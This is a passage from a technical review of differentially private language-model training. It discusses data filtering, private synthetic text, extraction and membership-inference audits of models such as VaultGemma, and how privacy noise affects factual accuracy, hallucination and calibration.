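A more drastic way to minimize data is to leave out entire documents or websites. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) turns the legal principle into the optimization problem of finding the smallest dataset that maintains the model's performance. This works best when a model has a single purpose, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, so whether a document is "necessary" depends on which abilities the developer decides to test.

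Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, show how much the choice of test matters. They studied websites that block AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may collect. They were concerned with copyright, but a developer could drop sources for privacy reasons in the same way. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The first used all of FineWeb-Edu, the second left out sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, and the third also left out 1,158 news publishers. The blocked sites held 8% of the tokens, and the news publishers about another 4%.

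The three models averaged 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6% on ten general benchmarks. The second model leads the first only because of Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against the first model's 52.2% (guessing would score 50%). Without Winogrande, the second model is about 0.3 points behind the first, which could easily be chance, so the conclusion that general ability hardly changed still seems right.

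Losses appeared in specialized knowledge. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from permitted sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including the medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same experiment with a model trained on only 90 billion tokens showed no clear benefit, so short training runs may not reveal this kind of loss.

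Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all the data got 28.9% right, compared with 27.5% for the one trained without blocked sites and 27.3% for the one trained without news. They interpret the lower scores as a loss of knowledge, but a gap of 1.4 points is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 questions.

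One reason for the small losses is that other sites republish the same text. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents contained a 50-word fragment that matched a *New York Times* article, and after filtering 0.267% still did. These copies help preserve capability, but they weaken privacy because dropping the site that first published someone's details leaves the copies from other sites in the data.

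Developers used this kind of filtering for the open model *Apertus* (2025). They checked sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and removed blocked content from all of the model's web data going back to 2013. Copyright opt-outs are a poor guide to the effect of removing personal data, because large publishers are overrepresented among the blocked sites, while private details are scattered across forums, blogs and public records. No controlled experiment appears to have removed all documents about private individuals from a large model's training data.

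### Replacing real text with synthetic text

Synthetic data could in principle preserve what is useful about a sensitive collection without including any real record. Usually, a developer fine-tunes a language model on the real text, samples many new documents from it, and trains the final model on those documents alone. If the fine-tuning uses DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee also covers the synthetic documents and any model trained on them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes this as the method that gives the best text when there is enough private data and compute.

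Many tests of such data have the flaw that Tramèr and colleagues criticized in tests of private fine-tuning. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContinuousBench* that a modern model can, for example, judge whether a film review is positive before it sees any training examples. They built a test on facts that the model couldn't already know, some about invented creatures with their own abilities and statistics, and others from news published after the model's training data ended. Each collection had roughly 200,000 records, and they chose facts that each appeared in about 200 records for the creatures and at least 200 for the news. They used the same starting model, Gemma 3 4B, to write the synthetic text and to learn from it, so that a stronger model couldn't add its own knowledge to the text.

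| What the model trained on | Creature questions correct | News questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real text | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text at ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text at ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text was almost as good as the original without differential privacy (DP), but adding DP removed nearly all of the new knowledge, even at ε = 100, a very weak guarantee. At ε = 10, the model did worse on the news questions than if it hadn't trained at all, perhaps because the synthetic articles contained plausible but false details.

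The private text still looked fairly realistic. The creature documents' score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles the original, fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. The model had learned the documents' style and structure but not their facts. A developer reading a few samples is most likely to notice style, so a quick inspection could be misleading.

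This loss comes from the training methods. DP itself doesn't require it, since its guarantee barely restricts what a model can learn from 200 records together. Liu and colleagues also privately fine-tuned the model directly on the real documents, and it did only slightly better, so most of the knowledge was already missing after private fine-tuning. They suggest clipping as a cause, since unexpected words such as names and numbers produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. On the news questions, private synthetic text began to help only when about 600 articles supported a fact.

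Private Evolution is an alternative method that avoids fine-tuning. A model generates documents, the method privately selects those most similar to the real data, and the model generates variations on them. With this method at ε = 10, a smaller Gemma model scored 0.2% on the creature questions, compared with 1.0% before training. Selection can't help if the model never generates the right fact.

Liu and colleagues' results concern new facts, so they don't necessarily apply to every use of synthetic text. A hospital that wants software to sort notes by department may only need synthetic notes that match the general style and vocabulary of real ones. But *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning also harms the language of the generated text, as measured by length, variety of vocabulary and grammar.

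Researchers disagree about whether synthetic clinical notes are good enough, even when they are generated without DP. Some studies cited in *Measuring the gap* found that synthetic notes resembled real ones closely enough to be useful, while others found that they missed the habits of particular institutions, and several reported noticeable drops in performance. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) reports no agreed way to measure the quality of synthetic notes. A hospital would therefore have to test them on its own task, which requires at least some real notes for comparison.

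## Leakage tests and what the cost buys

Privacy-preserving training reduces both a model's capability and how much it leaks. A privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage, and researchers estimate the actual amount by attacking the model.

### Membership inference and extraction

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the simplest attack labels low-loss records as members. Better attacks compare the loss with that of a reference model, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

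Membership inference attacks can be nearly perfect on a model fine-tuned without privacy protections, but they work poorly on pretrained models. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation on the Pile in which they often did little better than guessing.

Extraction is an attempt to recover the text itself. The tester gives the model the start of a training passage and compares its continuation with the original. Researchers can also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data, which lets them control how often each one appears. Even if a canary doesn't come out word for word, they can measure its exposure, a score from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They rank the canary by likelihood among a set of candidates C and calculate

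$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|C|-\log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With 1,000 candidates, a canary that ranks first scores about 10. One that the model never saw scores about 1.4 on average.

### Two audits of VaultGemma

Sinha and McKenna's team tested VaultGemma on about a million sequences drawn evenly from the sources in its training data. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each sequence and compared its output with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model in their comparison showed some detectable memorization.

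Diwan and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,460 selected sequences from the Pile and got a very different result. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly and almost 13% approximately:

| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

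The sequences came from a public competition. According to its documentation, archived as Ecosyste.ms' *Training Data Extraction Challenge*, the organizers designed them to be "somewhat easy-to-extract". They kept only passages whose endings GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model trained on the Pile, could reproduce exactly when given a prompt of suitable length. The 7.6% is therefore a rate for text that another model had already reproduced, and we can infer little from it about VaultGemma's training data as a whole. Google hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes these passages.

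The two results are compatible. If Google's sample was representative, finding no match in a million passages means the true rate is probably below 3 in a million. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens contain about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. At that rate, almost 400,000 of them, counting copies, could still be extractable, far more than the roughly 1,100 that Diwan and colleagues found.

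### Repeated text or predictable text?

VaultGemma might complete a passage because the passage appeared in many training sequences, each of which the guarantee protects separately. It might also complete one that is simply easy to predict. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit that helps to separate these explanations. If someone without access to the record could guess a secret with probability κ, then under (ε, δ)-DP

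$$\Pr[\text{extraction}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta.$$

One of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character fingerprint of a piece of data. Guessing 20 such characters is about as hard as guessing 80 coin tosses. The standard rule for groups of records extends the limit to a hash that appears in several sequences, and VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ then give:

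| Training sequences that contain the hash | Highest chance of extraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 13 or more | no limit |

Even if all 14,460 test passages were random strings with five copies each, the chance of extracting any of them would be below 1%. So, assuming Google implemented the algorithm correctly, the hash almost certainly appeared in more than five training sequences. This is easy to believe, because many web pages can list the hash of a popular file, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times.

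It is less clear how often the other passages occur. Diwan and colleagues say each one appears at least five times in the Pile, whereas *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* describes the competition's targets as "1-eidetic", meaning they appear only once. The count in Google's own dataset is the one that matters.

A model may complete a passage verbatim without having trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed passages that a model had reproduced from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also removed approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the surviving completions came from near copies, and few came from the model's ability to continue a pattern, such as counting.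 A privacy guarantee for single sequences treats near copies as separate records, as it does exact copies.

A control would show how much of the 7.6% is predictable. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) used one, giving passages from the Pile to GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset. Diwan and colleagues didn't, but their comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture, is still informative. VaultGemma's exact rate is 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, though some of that difference probably comes from its smaller size and weaker text prediction.

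The evidence on personal information is much more limited. Diwan and colleagues sent VaultGemma 200 requests for contact details and found that two answers matched real people. They caution that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization. The requests combined six templates with ten common first names, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so there were at most 60 different prompts and answers. A matching work email address could also be a good guess rather than a memorized one.

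### Leakage after private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence because the researchers know what the model trained on. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters in three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They prompted each model with the text that preceded a secret and checked whether it output the secret.

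| Model | Extracted at 10 copies, no privacy | Extracted at 50 copies, no privacy | Extracted at 50 copies, clipping only | Extracted at any frequency, ε = 5 | MNLI accuracy, no privacy | MNLI accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
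| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

DP-SGD stopped all 9,600 extraction attempts. Clipping alone reduced accuracy very little and helped at moderate repetition, cutting Gemma 2's extraction rate at ten copies from 88.1% to 40.8%, but it failed at 50 copies. VaultGemma's private pretraining gave no guarantee for the fine-tuning data, and when fine-tuned without DP, the model leaked almost half of the most repeated secrets.

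The private VaultGemma's accuracy on MNLI is no better than guessing among the three answers. A model that has learned so little from fine-tuning would be unlikely to leak much from it. These runs also used the same learning rate with and without privacy, which probably made the private models worse than necessary. Noor and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with settings chosen for each model. Gemma 2 2B then kept much more of its ability:

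| Training | MNLI accuracy | Exact answers when asked to list personal data in a text | Extracted at 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 87.2% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| ε = 8 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 0% |
| ε = 5 | 79.2% | 86.3% | 0% |
| ε = 3 | 78.9% | 84.8% | 0% |

Moving from no privacy to ε = 8 lowered MNLI accuracy by 7.6 points and removed all measured extraction. Tightening the budget to ε = 3 lowered accuracy by another 0.7 points. This greatly strengthened the formal guarantee, but measured extraction was already zero. VaultGemma lost more accuracy at ε = 8, falling from 59.9% to 37.7% on MNLI.

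Even weaker budgets can stop simple attacks. Du and colleagues planted roughly 90 copies of a sentence with a secret code, in about 0.25% of their training samples. After full fine-tuning or LoRA training without DP, GPT-2 could output the code in full. DP sharply reduced the code's exposure even at ε = 50, and smaller values of ε reduced it only a little further. In a membership test on GPT-2 XL, DP lowered the AUC for full fine-tuning from 0.98 to about 0.58, and a tighter budget again made little difference. Mivule saw the same plateau between ε = 8 and ε = 0.5 in a small clinical test.

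### Stronger attacks find more leakage

The plateau may partly reflect weak attacks. Marek and colleagues tested the same private models with two membership attacks. The weaker one used the original Pythia 1B as its reference model, which anyone can download. The stronger one used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way as the target, on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives the average AUC over four fine-tuning methods:

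| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | similar to the pretraining text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker | different from it | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Stronger | similar to the pretraining text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger | different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

At ε = 8, the weaker attack performs close to chance, but the stronger one still detects many members. Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection requires ε below about 0.1.

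Their own results give reason to doubt this advice. With a negligible δ, DP caps the AUC for a single record at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 0.525 at ε = 0.1. The stronger attack averaged more than 0.6 and reached 0.80 for full fine-tuning on GitHub code, so part of its success must come from something other than the influence of single records. The members and non-members may have differed systematically, or the reference model's training data may have included some of the non-members. The same problem could inflate the figures at ε = 8.

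Changing the fine-tuning method may reduce leakage with less loss of capability. On GitHub code, at the same perplexity of 4.8, Marek and colleagues found an AUC of 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. The artefact could affect these figures too, but LoRA usually had the better balance of leakage and perplexity in their tests.

Private fine-tuning removed little of what Pythia 1B had memorized during pretraining. Marek and colleagues tested it on 505 passages from the Pile that a larger Pythia model had memorized. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 460 of them.

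### Deduplication and masking under the same tests

Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B without DP on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. They extracted none of the secrets when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, and 98% when each appeared 50 times. Removing the duplicates would have protected these secrets about as well as DP-SGD did, without adding noise that reduces accuracy.

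Deduplication was less reliable in the runs with settings chosen for each model. When trained without differential privacy, Gemma 3 1B leaked about 30% of the secrets that appeared only once, though the rate varied widely between runs, and Gemma 2 2B leaked 7%. DP-SGD reduced both rates to zero. The planted copies were also identical, which made them easy to remove. In real data, the same phone number may appear in 50 different emails, and a tool that looks for repeated passages would miss every copy.

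None of these recent audits tests masking, which *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* recommended combining with DP.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A model that resists one attack may fail against another. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) points out that tests often use one model and a fixed prompt, while a real attacker can prompt repeatedly and may be able to query several sizes and versions of a model. Noor and colleagues sampled at most ten answers per secret and acknowledge that more samples or better prompts might reveal more.

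Passing a membership test doesn't rule out extraction either. Noor and colleagues tested whether three common privacy scores could predict which planted secrets would be extracted. Across the models trained without noise, the best score had an AUC of only 0.69, and a recent membership attack had an AUC of 0.54. To find out whether a model leaks phone numbers, a developer therefore has to try extracting them.

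The formal guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only for the protected unit. In Noor and colleagues' experiment at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, any attack has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of recovering a random ten-digit phone number that appears in one training example. For a number that appears in 50 examples, the general rule for groups gives no limit. The attacks failed on both, but a better attack could recover the repeated number without violating the guarantee.

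## Tests of factual accuracy and calibration

A language model that hasn't learned a fact can leave it out, say that it doesn't know, or make something up. Ramesh and colleagues tested how private models behave by counting their hallucinations, which are plausible claims that the evidence doesn't support. Private models hallucinated more than non-private ones, whether the privacy-preserving training was done during fine-tuning or pretraining.

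### Fine-tuning on new facts

The fine-tuning experiment used GPT-J-6B, whose pretraining data is public and contains nothing from after 2020. Ramesh and colleagues collected newer Wikipedia articles, 124 on AI and 231 on science. Most of the AI products didn't exist when the pretraining data ended, so GPT-J had almost no information about them, but many of the science topics had already appeared in other text. The AI articles covered overlapping subjects, so that a private model could learn about a company such as DeepSeek from several records. The team mixed these articles with 20,000 others from Wikipedia and trained LoRA adapters with and without DP.

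They then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. A scoring method called FactScore used another language model to split the text into short claims and check each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the article supported:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Articles from the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
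| Fine-tuned without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | not given |
| Fine-tuned on everything, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned on everything, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned on everything, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

Private fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the new topics but left knowledge from pretraining intact. The drops were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles, where a test comparing the worst response to each title gave a p-value of about 0.08. That drop was significant in a test that treated every response as independent, but responses to the same title aren't independent.

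Five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles at ε = 16. Both models had a FactScore of at least 50% on half of the articles and below 50% on the other half. In the higher-scoring half, the students found support in the source for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. They also rated fewer of the private model's claims as true, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.51. In the lower-scoring half, they found support for 19% of the non-private model's claims and 9% of the private model's, and gave both models similarly poor ratings for truth. FactScore agreed with the students less often on the private model's text, so it may understate the harm.

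The result for science articles is less certain. When Ramesh and colleagues used a small DeepSeek model as the checker at a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes a model favour its most likely words, the non-private model scored 48.6 and the ε = 8 model scored 46.9. At a temperature of 1.0, they scored 44.4 and 44.5.

### Missing knowledge or added errors?

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP shifts a model's output toward false content. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that the private models learned little from the new articles and wrote about the topics anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at ε = 8. Both private models still did slightly better than the model fine-tuned without the new articles.

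The privately trained models also made almost as many claims as the non-private model. Articles about AI contained an average of 10.2 claims at ε = 8 and 11.1 without privacy. All three models described AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for designing algorithms, incorrectly. The non-private model wrote that it generates molecular structures, the ε = 16 model described it as a first-person shooter, and the ε = 8 model described it as a free-to-play video game.

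The private models often repeated the same false claim in several responses. Among the repeated claims about AI topics, there were 49 supported claims for every 100 unsupported ones when the model was trained without privacy, and 34 when it was trained at ε = 8. Ramesh and colleagues take this as evidence that DP systematically biases models toward certain errors. But the model fine-tuned without the new articles had almost the same ratio, 35 to 100, so failing to learn the topic could be enough to produce repeated errors.

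They argue that the private models hadn't just reverted to their state before fine-tuning, because their next-word predictions had moved further from the original model's on new topics than on familiar ones. This shows that training changed the models, but not that it taught them correct facts. Another experiment gives some support to the simpler explanation. When the fine-tuning data contained only articles from the pretraining data, the private models scored higher than the non-private one on the new topics. On AI, for example, the private model scored 37.4 at ε = 8 and the non-private model scored 32.7. These figures may be unreliable, because two of the science averages in the same experiment are higher than their reported quartiles allow.

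Besides noise, the runs also differed in batch size and number of passes. The private models trained for 20 passes in batches of 4,096, and the non-private model trained for 15 passes in batches of eight, which gave it about 380 times as many updates. Private training needs large batches anyway, but a non-private run with the same batch size would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from clipping and noise.

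### VaultGemma's factual accuracy

Private pretraining had a larger effect. Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on VaultGemma and several non-private models, without any fine-tuning:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Other Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

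VaultGemma scored about 11 points below both newer Gemma models on science, but there was no matched baseline, so privacy-preserving training may not account for the whole gap.

VaultGemma tied with GPT-2 XL on science even though VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles. GPT-2 XL predates all of them, and its training data excluded Wikipedia. The 0.4-point difference is well within chance, and GPT-2 XL was about 4 points ahead when Ramesh and colleagues compared the worst response to each title.

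VaultGemma learned some newer facts, since it beat GPT-2 XL by more than 15 points on AI. Far more web pages discuss ChatGPT than neurosemiotics or the cancer exodus hypothesis, so this pattern fits the theory that private training mainly reduces a model's knowledge of rare facts. The two models also score similarly on several benchmarks, so VaultGemma's false claims may reflect its general ability rather than a separate tendency to invent things.

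### Why prediction leads to falsehoods

Even a perfectly trained non-private model can generate falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from general rules, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contains no errors and that the model writes without a prompt.

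Their result depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with probability one in a million, those statements appear in natural text at an average rate of one in a million each. The training data never includes every true statement, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to statements it hasn't seen. A classical estimate puts that probability close to the monofact rate, the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. False unseen statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the model can't tell them apart, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

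For n training examples, their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{monofact rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last two terms are usually tiny. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound does not imply that a model must hallucinate about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

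Miscalibration lowers the bound, but it reduces hallucination only if it moves probability toward known facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show this with a simpler quantity, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that gives such statements any probability will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For private training, the important question is whether the noise moves probability toward these unseen statements.

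### A two-word model with noise

Ramesh and colleagues examined this in a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. They borrowed the design from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, in which Miao and Kearns (2025) trained bigram models on facts about films and found that hallucination rose from about 0% to 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%.

In Ramesh and colleagues' version, each statement names one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places. They labeled 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements true and drew 200 of those as a training set. The model counts how often each word follows another and generates new statements in proportion to the counts. To make the model private, they added random noise to every count and set negative results to zero.

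Noise has to be added even to the counts of pairs that never occurred, because otherwise a zero would reveal that nobody in the data had eaten that food. There are 1,625 possible person–food and food–place pairs, and 200 statements can contain at most 400 of them. At least 1,225 counts therefore start at zero, and the noise makes about half of these positive. As a result, the model can produce hundreds of word pairs that never appeared in the data. The hallucination rate rose as the noise increased.

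Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make their models overconfident about those facts, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. Ramesh and colleagues saw a smaller and less regular reduction in their bigram model. This method has a drawback for developers who care about privacy, because repeated text leaks more easily.

### Flatter predictions and reordered words

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients and not to word counts, so Ramesh and colleagues also measured how widely the fine-tuned GPT-J models spread their predictions. One measure was the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. The other was the effective vocabulary size,

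$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),$$

where p_i is the probability of token i. It equals 4 if four tokens are equally likely, and about 1.2 if one of the four has a probability of 97% and the rest have 1% each. Both measures increased as the privacy budget became stricter.

Raising the sampling temperature also flattens a model's predictions but never changes their order. Suppose a model gives 60% to the correct birth year, 1982, 30% to 1983 and 10% to 1979. Doubling the temperature changes these to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so 1982 is still the most likely answer. Private training might instead produce 35%, 45% and 20%, making 1983 the most likely answer. Lowering the temperature would then make that wrong year even more likely.

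Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that flattening alone does little harm. The private models' predictions were also flatter on articles from the pretraining data, but their accuracy on those articles didn't fall. At each position in the text, the team compared the sets of tokens that covered 90% of the probability in the private and non-private models. At ε = 8, the average overlap (shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens in either set) was 0.70 on familiar articles and 0.62 on new ones. They conclude that DP preserves the order of tokens on familiar material but shifts probability to wrong answers on new material. However, the overlap would also fall if the non-private model had learned the new facts and the private one hadn't.

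Sampling at a lower temperature improved the private and non-private models by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. With a small Llama model as the checker, reducing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the non-private model's science score from 52.6 to 56.3 and the ε = 8 model's from 49.8 to 53.2, leaving the private model roughly 3 points behind.

### How often a fact must appear

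Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a private model needs to see a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country called Zephyria. Five facts appeared once in each pass through the data, another five appeared three times, and so on up to 60 times. Over 15 passes, the most frequent facts appeared 900 times each. They counted a group of facts as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

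| ε | Noise multiplier σ | Repetitions per pass, pretrained GPT-2 | Repetitions per pass, GPT-2 trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0 | 1 | not given |
| 1,311 | 0.1 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) | 30 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 60 | not learned at 60 |
| 13 | 0.7 | not learned at 60 | not learned at 60 |
| 6 | 1.0 | not learned at 60 | not learned at 60 |

Noise overwhelmed the updates at ε = 13 and below. The training set had only 580 statements, split into batches of about 64. The sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64C, where C is the clipping threshold. If the team used the smallest GPT-2, training updated about 85 million parameters, and at σ = 0.7 the noise had a length of about 6,500C, at least 100 times that of the summed gradients. Much of this noise would lie in directions that hardly matter, but evidently enough of it interfered with learning.

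These thresholds don't apply to every model with the same ε. VaultGemma used a far larger dataset and batches, so its noise-batch ratio was about 9,000 times smaller than that of the GPT-2 run at ε = 13. It could answer some trivia questions despite a stricter budget of ε = 2. A hospital with a few thousand records is closer to the GPT-2 experiment. Repeating a fact may not be enough on its own for a model to learn it, since Liu and colleagues' models learned little from about 200 records per fact at ε = 10.

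Theoretical work shows that privacy can greatly increase the number of examples a model needs, even when the model can still learn to produce accurate text. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra and Zhou, 2026) studies a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid ones. A private algorithm can do this for any countable collection of candidate languages. But for some collections of k languages, it needs a number of examples at least proportional to k/ε, while a non-private algorithm needs just one.

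### What perplexity misses

Most of the fine-tuning studies discussed earlier judge private models by perplexity, which can hide a loss of factual accuracy. Suppose one token in a 100-token passage gives the year of an event, and private training lowers the model's probability for the correct year from 50% to 1%. The average loss per token rises by 0.04 and the perplexity by about 4%. Slightly better predictions of punctuation and common words could offset these increases, even though the model would still get the year wrong.

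Ramesh and colleagues found that the private model at ε = 16 often wrote science articles with lower perplexity than the non-private model's, even though fewer of its claims were correct. This shows that fluent output can be false. However, they measured perplexity on the models' own text, while fine-tuning studies usually measure it on text written by people, so the finding doesn't directly test the usual measure.

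In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a compact transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts incorrectly but with very low perplexity. They also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models, because a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The proof doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary text, but because perplexity can miss them, a developer who needs a private model to state facts correctly should test facts directly.

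### Overconfident classifiers

Earlier research found that private classifiers, which choose among a few fixed labels, were too confident. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and Long, 2021) linked this to clipping. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) also reported that DP-SGD led to worse calibration than ordinary training.

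Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, tested this on pretrained language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa at ε = 8 and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and took

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

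where B_m is one group and n is the total number of predictions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, ε = 8 | ECE, no privacy | ECE, ε = 8 | ECE, ε = 8, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 7.0 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 91.4 | 85.0 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 9.2 |
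| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.4 | 86.9 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.2 | 89.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |

On MNLI, the private model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. Non-private models whose training was stopped early, at about the same accuracy, were much better calibrated, so lower accuracy didn't explain the overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed clipping but kept the noise, the calibration error fell sharply.

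A small example shows how clipping can cause overconfidence. Suppose ten training examples look identical to a model, but eight have label A and two have label B, so the right confidence in A is 80%. At 80%, each A example pulls the model toward A with a force of 0.2, each B example pulls the other way with a force of 0.8, and the total pulls balance. If clipping limits every pull to 0.1, the total pull at 80% is 0.8 toward A and only 0.2 toward B, so the model keeps moving toward A until the pulls balance again at 97.5%.

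The correction in the last column is temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the private data and used DP-SGD to learn a single number that divides all the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Because the two parts of the data share no records, the overall ε doesn't rise. Across seven text and image tasks, temperature scaling and a similar method reduced the calibration error by an average factor of 3.1, with little loss of accuracy. Bu and colleagues proposed scaling all gradients by the same factor and discarding very large ones, but this barely changed the error on these text tasks.

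A small experiment suggests that calibration also depends on the privacy budget. In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026), DP-SGD had a calibration error of 2.3% at ε = 8 and 3.4% at ε = 0.5 on images of handwritten digits.

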